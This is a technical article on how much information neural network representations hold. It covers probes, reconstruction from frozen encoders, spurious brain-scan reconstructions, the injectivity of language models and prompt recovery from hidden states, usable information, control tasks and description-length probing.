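The top two logits, for "yes" and "no", revealed almost nothing about colour, but a few dozen revealed nearly as much as the internal activations. Some of this information could have come from the question, which often named the colour. Fedzechkina and colleagues therefore separately tested properties of the object that the question had not mentioned. The probes still predicted these with high accuracy, though less well than the mentioned ones.

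Many commercial services show users only the 20 highest logits. With that restriction, accuracy for colour fell to 48 percent, still four times the baseline. In ordinary photographs, a probe identified whether a person was present even though the question was about something else. Its accuracy was 94 percent from internal activations and 58 percent from the 20 visible logits, compared with 50 percent for guessing. These probes recover single facts rather than pictures, but they show that the scores behind even a one-word answer can reveal other things about the scene.

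### Sharp pictures from frozen encoders

The most detailed reconstructions come from research on image generation. In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025), Zheng, Ma and colleagues froze encoders that other groups had trained and added large image decoders. They trained each decoder to minimise

ω<sub>L</sub> LPIPS(*x̂*, *x*) + L1(*x̂*, *x*) + ω<sub>G</sub> λ GAN(*x̂*, *x*),

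where *x* is the original, *x̂* is the reconstruction, and ω<sub>L</sub>, ω<sub>G</sub> and λ are weights. L1 is the absolute difference between pixels, and LPIPS compares the two pictures using the activations of another recognition network. The GAN term rewards pictures that a further network, trained alongside the decoder, cannot tell from real photographs. It discourages grey averages, but it also rewards the decoder for making up plausible detail.

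The table compares three encoders with SD-VAE, a widely used autoencoder trained only to compress and restore images. The last column gives the accuracy of a linear probe that predicts the ImageNet category.

| Encoder | Reconstruction score (rFID, lower is better) | Category accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MAE-B | 0.16 | 68.0% |
| DINOv2-B | 0.49 | 84.5% |
| SigLIP2-B | 0.53 | 79.1% |
| SD-VAE | 0.62 | 8.0% |

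All three encoders support both recognition and reconstruction. This is least surprising for MAE, which was trained to fill in the missing pixels of partly hidden pictures. DINOv2 and SigLIP2 were never trained to reproduce pixels, and many researchers had assumed that encoders like them lose low-level detail.

The comparison with SD-VAE flatters the frozen encoders, however. DINOv2-B represents a picture of 256 by 256 pixels with 196,608 numbers, exactly as many as the picture has, while SD-VAE uses 4,096. The score also measures something other than faithful copying. It is a Fréchet distance between two collections of pictures, computed from the activations of a recognition network:

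‖μ<sub>1</sub> − μ<sub>2</sub>‖² + Tr(Σ<sub>1</sub> + Σ<sub>2</sub> − 2(Σ<sub>1</sub>Σ<sub>2</sub>)<sup>1/2</sup>).

Here μ<sub>1</sub> and μ<sub>2</sub> are the average activations for the originals and the reconstructions, and Σ<sub>1</sub> and Σ<sub>2</sub> are their covariances. The formula doesn't pair each reconstruction with its original, so a decoder that returned all the right photographs in the wrong order would get a perfect score of zero. *Rethinking the Reconstruction-Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders* (2026) also evaluates such decoders with PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, which compare each reconstruction with its original.

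Singh, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders*, acknowledge that the original method reconstructs images less well than specialised autoencoders. They greatly improved reconstruction without retraining the encoder by giving the decoder the sum of the encoder's last several layers instead of only the final one. Earlier layers keep finer spatial detail, so reconstructing from a single layer can understate how much of the image the whole network retains.

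### When the decoder invents the picture

The more a decoder has learned about how the world looks, for example by training on millions of photographs, the better it can produce good pictures from poor representations. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024), Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues inverted VGG19, a 19-layer recognition network, in three ways. Adjusting the pixels directly gave reasonable pictures up to about the 11th layer. A weak image prior extended this to the 13th layer, and a generator trained on natural images extended it to the 15th. The representations were the same each time, so a reader can't tell from the picture alone how much came from the network and how much from the prior.

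They mainly studied two well-known methods for reconstructing what a person sees, one by Takagi and Nishimoto and the other, Brain-Diffuser, by Ozcelik and VanRullen. These methods start from brain scans instead of a network's representation. A linear model translates the scan into features used by AI systems, including CLIP features, which capture what a picture is about. A diffusion model, the kind of generator behind many text-to-image tools, then produces a picture from those features. The results looked strikingly realistic.

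Shirakawa and colleagues destroyed the information in the scans by shuffling each voxel's values across the test pictures. They then followed Takagi and Nishimoto's published procedure of generating five pictures and keeping the one most similar to the target, and still obtained convincing reconstructions. Selecting the picture by its similarity to the target had introduced information about the target that did not come from the scans. Ozcelik and VanRullen had not selected pictures this way, and a later report used the fairer procedure of showing three of the five pictures, chosen at random.

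Besides selection, another problem was that the test pictures in the original brain dataset closely resembled the training pictures. The photographs fell into about 40 groups, such as airplanes, giraffes and tennis. On a second dataset without this overlap, both methods did much worse and turned simple geometric shapes into realistic but wrong pictures. An older method that used VGG19 features gave faithful results on both datasets. When the researchers left a whole group out of training, in many cases the CLIP features predicted from the scans never pointed to the correct group.

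The translation step explains much of this. For a linear model of this kind, the predicted features always have the form

*ŷ* = Σ *m*<sub>i</sub> *y*<sub>i</sub>,

where the *y*<sub>i</sub> are the features of the training pictures and the weights *m*<sub>i</sub> depend on the scan. Any scan, even a meaningless one, yields a mixture of familiar features, which the generator then draws as a photograph. Shirakawa and colleagues call this output dimension collapse. They conclude that the reconstructions were largely a mixture of classification and hallucination. The scans did contain information, but much of it seems to have been about the type of scene.

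The translation problem should be much milder for artificial networks than for brains. Brain scans are noisy and scarce, with about 30,000 samples per person in the larger dataset, while a frozen encoder can supply noise-free representations of millions of pictures. In either case, the generator can invent detail.

### Checks that separate recovery from invention

Realism is poor evidence that a reconstruction is genuine once generators routinely produce realistic images. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, illustrate this with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a genuine reconstruction passes a test divided by the probability that a spurious one does. If 95 percent of genuine and 90 percent of spurious reconstructions look realistic, the ratio is only 1.06. If the test is to pick out the right original from 100 candidates, and 90 percent of genuine and 1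 percent of spurious reconstructions pass, the ratio is 90. These numbers are hypothetical, but the point also follows from the data-processing inequality, which implies that sharpening a picture after decoding cannot add information about the original.

The candidates have to be hard to tell apart. Many studies use only two, the original and one random alternative. Suppose the test pictures fall into *k* equally common categories, and the reconstruction shows only the category. Shirakawa and colleagues calculate the expected accuracy as

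0.5/*k* + (1 − 1/*k*) *q*,

where *q* is the accuracy when the two candidates belong to different categories. With two categories and *q* = 1, the reconstruction passes 75 percent of the time without containing any detail. They used a much harder test, in which the features predicted from a scan had to match the correct picture better than any of 8,859 training pictures. CLIP features passed almost 0 percent of the time, while VGG19 features did moderately well.

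The comparison should also use a measure that the decoder did not optimise. Kamitani and Shirakawa describe a case where reconstructions from CLIP features won about 75 percent of two-way comparisons in CLIP's feature space, but their pixel correlation with the originals was close to chance.

A negative control repeats the whole procedure, including any selection of the best pictures, with representations that contain no information about the target. In their review *Seeing Without Seeing*, Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026), a separate group, propose combining such controls into a single measure of how much the output depends on the brain signal. They include a control within the same category to expose a decoder that gets only the category right. They have not yet validated the measure on independent data.

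Methods with a translation step also need to be tested by giving the generator the picture's true features instead of the predicted ones. When Shirakawa and colleagues did this, the two diffusion methods produced pictures with the right subject but the wrong appearance, so even a perfect translation would not have let these methods recover the picture the person saw.

With an artificial network, the experimenter can also edit the input to include a feature that is unlikely given the decoder's training data, as with the blue apple. If the reconstruction follows the edit, the representation must have contained that feature. The digits on a number plate are a good target because a decoder cannot infer them from the rest of the scene. If it reproduces the right digits for plates that were not in its training data, they came from the representation.

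## Information that is present and information that can be read out

When a reconstruction lacks some detail, either the representation has lost it or the decoder could not read it. For language models, a theorem from 2025 almost rules out the first explanation. It shows that, in the idealised mathematics, the numbers a model computes at the end of a prompt determine every word of the prompt. The representation then contains, in Shannon's sense, all the information in the prompt, so whether it contains a particular fact depends only on the prompt. A more useful measure counts only the information that a given kind of decoder can extract.

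### Different prompts, different states

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next token. Most current models are left-to-right transformers. In each layer, they compute a list of activations for each token, called its hidden state. A token's hidden state can depend on that token and earlier ones but not on later ones, so only the last token's state can depend on the whole prompt.

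Some steps inside a transformer discard information. Layer normalisation, for example, subtracts the average from a list of numbers before rescaling it, so two lists that differ by a constant come out identical. One might therefore expect some pairs of prompts to end in the same state. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that this almost never happens under four conditions:

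- The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite.
- Every component is real-analytic, meaning that near any point it equals a convergent power series. Common smooth activation functions such as GELU qualify, but ReLU, which has a kink at zero, does not.
- The starting weights come from a random distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

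With probability one, any two different prompts then give different last-token states. Mathematicians call such a map injective.

For the proof, take two prompts *s* and *s*′ and consider the squared distance between their states *r* as a function of the weights θ:

*h*(θ) = ‖*r*(*s*; θ) − *r*(*s*′; θ)‖².

Combining real-analytic functions gives another one, so *h* is real-analytic. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, in the way that a curve has no area. A single setting of the weights with *h* above zero rules out the first case. If the prompts differ in their last token, the weights can make the final state a copy of that token's embedding. If they differ earlier, one attention head, a component that moves information between positions, can copy the first differing token into the final state. The set of weights that make these two prompts collide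 therefore has no volume. There are only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the set of weights that make any pair collide also has no volume, and a random draw has zero probability of landing in it.

Training could in principle push the weights into this set, but Nikolaou and colleagues show that a gradient step can only stretch or bend a region of weights. It cannot flatten a region with volume into one without, except on a set that itself has no volume. Someone can still create collisions on purpose, for example by giving two tokens identical embeddings. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the analysis to every layer and lists some common practices that the proof doesn't cover, including gradient clipping and low-precision training. The theorem is therefore a strong reason to expect injectivity in most real models, but it doesn't guarantee it.

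Tests on trained models agree with it. Nikolaou and colleagues collected 100,000 prompts from sources such as Wikipedia, web pages and computer code, compared the last-token states of all 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions in any model or layer. The threshold for a collision was a distance of 0.000001. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest states were 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 apart halfway through and 0.620 apart at the end. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states and added every token in the vocabulary to each, one at a time. For Gemma3-1B, this gave more than 343 billion pairs, again without a collision.

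### Recovering the prompt

Injectivity means only one prompt fits a given state, but it provides no way to find that prompt. A 20-token prompt for GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, could be any of roughly 10<sup>94</sup> sequences. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SIPIT, avoids this search by using the states at every position in one layer. It also needs a copy of the model to compute the state each guess would produce.

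1. The first state depends only on the first token. SIPIT runs the model on candidate tokens until one of them reproduces the state.
2. The second state depends on the first token, which SIPIT now knows, and on the second. SIPIT keeps the first token fixed and tries candidates for the second.
3. It continues in this way to the end of the prompt.

Each position takes at most one trial per vocabulary token, so a 20-token prompt takes at most about a million trials. SIPIT shortens the search by using the gradient of the mismatch to choose promising candidates. It recovered all 100 test prompts from GPT-2 Small exactly, including some made of random tokens, in an average of 28 seconds each. Trying candidates in random order also worked but took more than an hour per prompt.

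Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem implies that the last state alone determines the prompt, but they left open how to recover the prompt from it efficiently. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the theorem to a model's next-token probabilities and notes that trained decoders can often recover the prompt from these probabilities in practice.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, examined how a different search fails. They used a vector that need not match any real token in place of the unknown token's embedding, and adjusted it by gradient descent to bring the model's state close to the observed one. They then looked up the nearest real tokens, tested them in order of distance, and kept the first that reproduced the state. The table gives their results for ten-token prompts from web pages, using the last-layer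 states of GPT-2 Small.

| Maximum steps per token | Maximum candidates tested | Prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 100 | 35.0% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 66.9% |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | 97.5% |

The network was the same in each row, so the low scores reflect the limits of the search and not missing information. On a sample of 100 prompts, the most thorough of these settings recovered 96, while SIPIT recovered all 100. Most of the search's errors involved very common tokens such as "and" and "of", whose embeddings lie close together. The search recovered names, digits and technical terms almost perfectly, so if a user mentioned their location, it would be among the easier things to extract.

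Słowikowski and Majewski could also detect the search's mistakes without the original prompt. They fed each recovered prompt back into the model and compared the resulting states with the observed ones. By the end of a prompt, the accumulated mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger for wrong recoveries than for correct ones. An ordinary probe can't be checked this way, because a label such as "thick" or "thin" is not enough to recompute the representation.

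### A classifier that keeps the whole picture

The theorem does not cover image networks, and some of them do appear to discard detail, as DETR did with colour. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, showed that a good classifier does not have to. Their network splits its activations into two halves, *x* and *x̃*, and each block computes

*x*<sub>j+1</sub> = S(*x̃*<sub>j</sub>)

*x̃*<sub>j+1</sub> = *x*<sub>j</sub> + F(*x̃*<sub>j</sub>),

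where S only rearranges the numbers and F is a small convolutional network. To undo a block, one reverses the rearrangement to get *x̃*<sub>j</sub>, computes F(*x̃*<sub>j</sub>) again and subtracts it from *x̃*<sub>j+1</sub> to get *x*<sub>j</sub>. This works even if F itself has no inverse.

The network discards information only after the last block, when it averages the activations over the picture and turns them into a thousand category scores. A version with about as many weights as ResNet-50 misclassified 26.7 percent of ImageNet pictures, compared with 24.7 percent for ResNet-50. A version with 181 million weights, about seven times as many, matched ResNet-50's error rate. Running the smaller version backwards from the last block reconstructed the pictures with a relative error of about three parts in a million.

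Every block's output therefore contains all the information about the category that the picture does. But when Jacobsen and colleagues trained linear classifiers on successive blocks, accuracy rose with depth, much as it did for Alain and Bengio's probes on ResNet-50. The classifiers did not receive everything the network kept, because Jacobsen's group first averaged each block's output over the picture. Even so, the network must have made the category easier to read out by rearranging information that was already there.

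### Rounding and noise

The injectivity theorem concerns real numbers, but computers store activations with limited precision. A last-token state in Llama-3.1-8B consists of 4,096 numbers, so at 16 bits each it can hold at most 65,536 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 can carry about 17 bits. There are therefore more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens, a length well within the model's limit, than possible states, so some of these prompts must share a state. Strict injectivity thus fails on a real computer, but nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, so the count doesn't show that any two meaningful texts share a state.

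Von Strauss calculates how coarse the rounding can be before it causes collisions. If a state has *d* numbers and the rounding step is δ, rounding moves each number by at most δ/2 and the whole state by at most √*d* δ/2. Two states that are at least *m* apart therefore stay distinct if

δ < *m*/√*d*.

Nikolaou and colleagues found a distance of 0.129 halfway through Llama-3.1-8B. At that distance, any rounding step below 0.002 avoids collisions, and a coarser one may too. In von Strauss's tests on Llama and Qwen models, rounding the activations to 8 bits caused no collisions among the sampled prompts, and rounding to 4 bits caused a modest number, mostly in the deeper layers.

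Rounding the weights is less of a problem, because a model with rounded weights can still compute finely graded activations. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models with 4-bit weights, and SIPIT recovered all the test prompts from two of those models.

Noise has a similar effect to rounding. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that SIPIT still succeeds if the noise at each position is less than half the distance between the states that any two candidate tokens would produce. The amount of noise matters only relative to the size of the activations. *DeepInvert* (2026) reports tests of a defence that adds the same amount of noise to the hidden states of every model. Activations were about 6.5 times as large as the noise in Llama3-8B but only 1.5 times as large in Qwen3.5-27B, and a trained decoder recovered less from Qwen. Trained decoders with several layers were also more robust to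 noise than methods that search directly for a matching embedding.

Rounding and noise can permanently remove information. If two prompts can produce exactly the same state, no decoder can determine with certainty which of them produced it.

### Why presence alone means little

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, worked out what injectivity implies for probing five years before the theorem. They assumed that the language model BERT gives every sentence a different representation. Let S be the sentence, R its representation and Y any property of the sentence, such as its grammar. One can compute R from S and, with unlimited computing power, S from R. By the data-processing inequality, neither computation can add information about Y, so

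I(Y; S) ≥ I(Y; R) ≥ I(Y; S),

and the two amounts are equal. Anyone who knows what the sentence contains already knows what the representation contains. Training makes no difference either. The 2025 theorem also holds for a transformer with random weights, so in the idealised case an untrained model's state contains as much information about whether a film review is favourable as a trained model's.

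Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails on a language model's states, missing information is not the reason. If "contain" has Shannon's meaning, Drexler's second inference, from failure to probable absence, would then be wrong about almost anything in the prompt. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) uses a more practical standard and counts a model as invertible only if someone can find the inverse.

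### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from the example of an encrypted message. The encrypted message determines the original text, so the two have the same mutual information with the sender's plans. But a reader without the key can predict the plans only from the original. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a class V of decoders, such as all linear ones.

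A decoder *f* in the class takes a representation *r* and assigns a probability *f*[*r*](*y*) to each answer *y*. It can also receive an empty input, ∅, and must then assign the same probabilities every time. The best average log loss that the class can reach or approach, with and without the representation, is

H<sub>V</sub>(Y | R) = inf<sub>*f* in V</sub> E[−log<sub>2</sub> *f*[R](Y)]

H<sub>V</sub>(Y | ∅) = inf<sub>*f* in V</sub> E[−log<sub>2</sub> *f*[∅](Y)].

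Usable information is the difference:

I<sub>V</sub>(R → Y) = H<sub>V</sub>(Y | ∅) − H<sub>V</sub>(Y | R).

Xu and colleagues require that decoders in the class be able to ignore the representation. Access to the representation therefore never raises the best achievable loss, so usable information is never negative. It is zero if R and Y are independent, and it equals mutual information if the class contains every possible decoder. Most practical classes can at least match the overall frequency of each answer. For these classes, H<sub>V</sub>(Y | ∅) is the entropy of Y, and usable information can't exceed mutual information.

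Usable information is also easier to measure than mutual information, which is hard to estimate between long lists of numbers. To estimate usable information, researchers can train a decoder with the representation and another without it, then subtract the first decoder's loss from the second's. Xu and colleagues prove that the error of an estimate from N examples typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, with a larger bound on the error for more complex classes of decoders.

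### An example with two bits

Let *a* and *b* be independent fair coin tosses, written as 0 or 1. The representation is the pair (*a*, *b*), and the target is *a* XOR *b*, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match.

| *a* | *b* | *a* XOR *b* | *ab* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The target is 1 half the time, so its entropy is one bit. The pair determines the target, so the mutual information between them is also one bit.

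Now let the class be logistic regression, the two-answer version of a linear probe. It computes a score *z* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*a* + *w*<sub>2</sub>*b* + *c* and assigns probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>) to the answer 1. The loss is log<sub>2</sub>(1 + e<sup>*z*</sup>) if the correct answer is 0, and log<sub>2</sub>(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>) if it is 1.

The scores in the four rows are *c*, *c* + *w*<sub>2</sub>, *c* + *w*<sub>1</sub> and *c* + *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>. The two rows with answer 0 have the same average score as the two with answer 1, namely *m* = *c* + (*w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>)/2. Both loss curves bend upwards, so the average loss over two rows is at least the loss at their average score. The average over all four rows is therefore at least

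½ [log<sub>2</sub>(1 + e<sup>*m*</sup>) + log<sub>2</sub>(1 + e<sup>−*m*</sup>)],

which is smallest at *m* = 0, where it equals one bit. The best logistic regression can do is give both answers a probability of one half, as it would without the representation. The usable information is zero.

Adding the product *ab* to the representation as a third number lets logistic regression use the score *z* = *k*(*a* + *b* − 2*ab* − ½), which is *k*/2 whenever the answer is 1 and −*k*/2 whenever it is 0. As *k* grows, the loss approaches zero, so the usable information is one bit. The mutual information has not changed, because anyone who knows *a* and *b* can multiply them.

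Computing the product created usable information, which the data-processing inequality forbids for Shannon information. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) more carefully describes the computation as making existing information more usable without creating new information.

The choice of loss matters as well as the class of decoders. The rule "answer 1 unless both bits are 0" is linear and gets three of the four rows right, so a linear decoder can beat guessing on accuracy. The usable information is still zero because it depends on log loss, and any logistic regression that leans towards this rule loses at least as much on the row it gets wrong as it gains on the other three.

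A small transformer trained on moves from the board game Othello provides a close parallel in a real network. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) recounts an experiment by Nanda and colleagues in which linear probes distinguished black discs from white ones with only 62 to 75 percent accuracy. Probes that distinguished the current player's discs from the opponent's reached 99 percent. A disc's colour is the XOR of whose turn it is and whose disc it is, so anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one answer into the other. A linear probe could easily read ownership from the network's activations, but it could not perform the XOR needed to get from ownership to colour.

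The survey also lists properties that networks arrange in other shapes. For example, some language models represent the days of the week around a circle. A linear probe can miss such information that a more flexible decoder would find.

### The strongest decoder or a simple one

Pimentel and colleagues argue that researchers should always use the best-performing probe they can train, however complex it is. If a decoder *q* has an average log loss of H<sub>q</sub>(Y | R), then

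I(Y; R) ≥ H(Y) − H<sub>q</sub>(Y | R).

Every decoder thus gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the decoder with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound. On this view, a researcher who chooses a weak probe gets a worse estimate.

Their own experiments show how far even strong decoders can fall short. They predicted parts of speech in eleven languages from BERT's representations and from fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every sentence. For each estimate, they trained 50 neural networks and kept the best. They assumed that BERT's representation of a word determines the word, which means it must contain at least as much information as the word's fastText vector. Yet their estimates for BERT were lower in six of the eleven languages, so the decoders had missed information that was present. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech remained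 with BERT, compared with 0.23 with fastText.

Alain and Bengio favour linear probes because they want to measure how close an earlier layer's representation is to a form that the classifier's last layer could use. The last layer is itself linear, so a linear probe can measure this. They stress that neural networks produce computationally useful representations, and information content does not measure that usefulness.

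Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, add that if a representation preserves the whole input, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough training data can learn any task from it, so its success may show only that the probe has learned the task. They tested for this with control tasks, which have arbitrary labels, and recommend probes that do well on the real task but badly on the control task. On representations from the language model ELMo, a linear probe labelled parts of speech with 97.2 percent accuracy, and a probe with an extra layer reached 97.3 percent. Using a simple probe lowered accuracy more when the task was to find the word on which each word grammatically depends. The simplest probe scored 89.0 percent and the most complex 93.9 percent.

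The two sides agree on more than it seems. Pimentel and colleagues accept that a simple probe may reveal how a representation is organised, and call for a rigorous measure of how easily information can be extracted. They object to treating the simple probe's score as the amount of information present. The strongest decoder tests whether the information can be recovered from the representation at all, while a simple one tests whether the network has put it in a form that needs little further work.

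Drexler's monitor is meant to detect whether a kind of information is present, so it needs strong decoders. In practice, this means training several decoders of different complexity and using the one that does best on fresh examples, because a complex decoder trained on too little data can do worse than a simple one.

Without some limit on what counts as a decoder, the monitor will almost always conclude that the information can be read out of a language model's hidden states. The sensible limit depends on who might read the representation. If another component will receive the hidden states, the monitor's decoders should be at least as capable as that component and have at least as much training data. If the states might reach someone with a copy of the model, the decoders must include SIPIT, so everything in the prompt counts as readable. For this reason, Nikolaou and colleagues argue that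 data-protection rules should treat stored hidden states like the user's text.

A simple decoder is better for finding out what the network itself has inferred. Suppose a user gives a language model two street names but not the city. A strong decoder could recover the street names from the hidden states and infer the city from what it learned in its own training, even if the language model had never connected the streets with the city. If a linear probe predicts the right city for streets that were not in the probe's training examples, that is much better evidence that the model made the connection.

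## Telling what the representation holds from what the decoder supplies

A decoder can correctly predict a property that the representation does not record. It may combine simpler facts from the representation with a rule it learned from its training examples, as with the two street names. Or it may read a different property that usually occurs with the one it predicts, as the horse classifier did.

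### Control tasks

In Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiments, a probe receives ELMo's representation of one word in a sentence and chooses among 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. Many words nearly always have the same tag. A probe could therefore identify the word and assign the tag it usually had in the training examples, even if the representation contained no information about grammar.

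Hewitt and Liang's control task measures how well a probe can memorise tags for individual words. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it every time the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as a verb. Nothing in ELMo's training text reflected these tags, so a probe can get them right only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

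| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer raises the score by a tenth of a point on the real tags and by more than 21 points on the random ones. A probe that memorises this well could have scored high on the real tags without using much information from ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units barely lowers the score on the real tags and makes memorising much harder. Dropout, a popular way to restrain probes by switching off random activations during training, did not reliably help.

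The larger probe also often tagged the word "Systems" in a company name as a plural proper noun, although the correct tag was singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined two facts, that the word was part of a name and that it ended in "s". The linear probe made this mistake much less often.

Accuracy on the random tags depends on the representation as well as the probe. The same linear probe got 71.2 percent of them right from ELMo's first layer and 65.2 percent from its second, where the word itself is harder to identify. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a control accuracy of 74.5 percent for a different kind of probe, and disputes the assumption that such a score reflects only the probe. Pimentel and colleagues object that the control task looks nothing like language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences, but it has only one tag in the control task, so the best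 strategy is to memorise each word's tag. A probe with a low control score is therefore bad at memorising words, but it might still be able to learn grammatical rules from its training examples.

### Measuring the effort behind a score

Two probes can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of training data. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, combine accuracy and effort in a single number. They imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the representations, and the sender must send the labels, which only the sender has, in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that assigns probability *p* to the correct label, sending that label takes −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits. A good probe lets the sender use few bits, but the receiver does not have the trained probe at the start.

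In the version that is easiest to use, called online coding, the two sides train the probe as they go:

1. The sender transmits the first 0.1 percent of the labels without a probe, at log<sub>2</sub> K bits each for K possible labels.
2. Both sides train identical probes on these labels, and the sender uses the probe's predictions to encode the next block.
3. Both retrain on everything sent so far, and the sender encodes a further block. Each block roughly doubles the number of labels sent, until none are left.

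The total is the description length:

L = *t*<sub>1</sub> log<sub>2</sub> K − Σ<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>i</sub>(next block of labels | their representations),

where *t*<sub>1</sub> is the number of labels in the first block and *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probe trained on the first *i* blocks. If a few examples are enough to learn the task, the later blocks take few bits. If the probe has to memorise each word separately, every new word is expensive.

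Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a probe with two large hidden layers.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kbit | 302 kbit |
| First layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kbit | 515 kbit |
| Second layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kbit | 717 kbit |

On the word embeddings, where each word has the same vector in every sentence, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones. Description length correctly ranked the real task as easier for all ten probe designs tested on this layer, while accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly for eight of them. A second method, which counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights, gave similar results. It also removes unnecessary units from the probe, leaving 33 to 75 per hidden layer for the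 real tags and 137 to 481 for the random ones.

Online coding depends heavily on how well a probe does with few examples, which can vary for reasons unrelated to the information in the representation. In *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) trained probes to name the grammatical relation between two words. ELMo's first layer always beat its shorter word embeddings. When they repeated each embedding to match the first layer's length, the embeddings did better until the probe had about 2,000 training examples, even though the second copy added no information. It is therefore safest to compare description lengths between representations with the same number of activations.

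### Untrained encoders

In Alain and Bengio's digit network, probes worked well even when the network's weights were random. Language models behave similarly. Voita and Titov made a copy of ELMo with the trained word embeddings but random weights in all the layers above them. The table compares probes on the embeddings alone, on the first random layer and on the first trained layer, with description lengths in brackets.

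| Task | Embeddings only | Random layer | Trained layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3% (462 kbit) | 95.7% (294) | 97.8% (192) |
| Type of phrase | 75.9% (1,149 kbit) | 77.6% (1,081) | 86.4% (570) |
| Grammatical relation | 80.9% (175 kbit) | 90.3% (106) | 94.0% (74) |
| Type of named entity | 92.3% (40 kbit) | 93.5% (35) | 95.0% (27) |

The random layer mixes each word's embedding with those of the words around it. The mixing is arbitrary but fixed, so a probe can learn to extract useful facts from the result. Random mixing provided most of the improvement over the embeddings for grammatical relations, but very little of it for types of phrase.

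If a decoder does equally well on a trained and an untrained encoder, the result is no evidence that training put the information there, but both representations still contain it. Someone monitoring a component for home addresses has reason to worry if a decoder finds them, even if an untrained component would also have passed them on.

A probe can also reach nearly the same accuracy on two representations by using different information. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored 96.6 percent on real part-of-speech tags from ELMo's second layer and 96.3 percent from an untrained encoder. On random tags, fixed for each distinct word, it scored 65.2 and 75.7 percent, so words were harder to identify from the trained layer. Since the probe predicted the real tags just as well from that layer, it must have relied more on something other than the word itself.

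Kunz and Kuhlmann point out that a trained encoder may beat an untrained one because training preserved the surrounding words in a form the decoder can use more easily, so the better result does not show that training added grammar.

### Properties that occur together

Kunz and Kuhlmann trained probes to predict a word's neighbours from that word's representation alone, with 8,282 possible answers. Using BERT's best layers, the probes predicted the next word correctly 62 percent of the time and the previous word 51 percent. Accuracy fell to 24 percent for words two places away and 15 percent for words three away. In BERT's input layer, where the model has not yet combined the words, accuracy was between 6 and 12 percent for all these positions.

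A probe that receives one word's representation also has access to much of the nearby text. It might learn, for example, that words right after "the" are usually nouns. Kunz and Kuhlmann's context-only hypothesis is that a probe for grammar uses only the identities of the neighbouring words. They argue that control tasks, untrained encoders and small probes all fail to rule this out, but they did not show that grammar probes work this way.

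Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, separate correlated properties by reversing the direction of the prediction. Their encoding probe predicts the representation from several candidate properties at once:

1. List the properties of each input, such as the word, its grammatical role and the speaker.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts every activation from all of these properties.
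3. Measure the unexplained variance on fresh examples, which is the squared prediction error divided by the total variation in the activations.
4. Remove one property, fit the regression again and see how much the unexplained variance rises.

If grammatical role predicts the activations only because it tends to occur with certain words, removing it from the list of properties used for prediction will make little difference to the error, as long as the words remain in the list. If the error rises, grammatical role explains something that the other listed properties do not.

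Shen and colleagues tested this on wav2vec2, a speech model. Ordinary decoders identified the speaker with 94.5 percent accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 percent, but these scores are not comparable because the tasks differ in difficulty and in the number of possible answers. In the encoding probe, speech sounds explained more of the representation than the speaker did. After the model was trained further to identify speakers, its top layers were almost entirely about the speaker, but a decoder could still recover speech sounds from them at better than chance. A decoder can therefore read a property that accounts for only a tiny part of the representation, so a low contribution in the encoding probe doesn't guarantee privacy.

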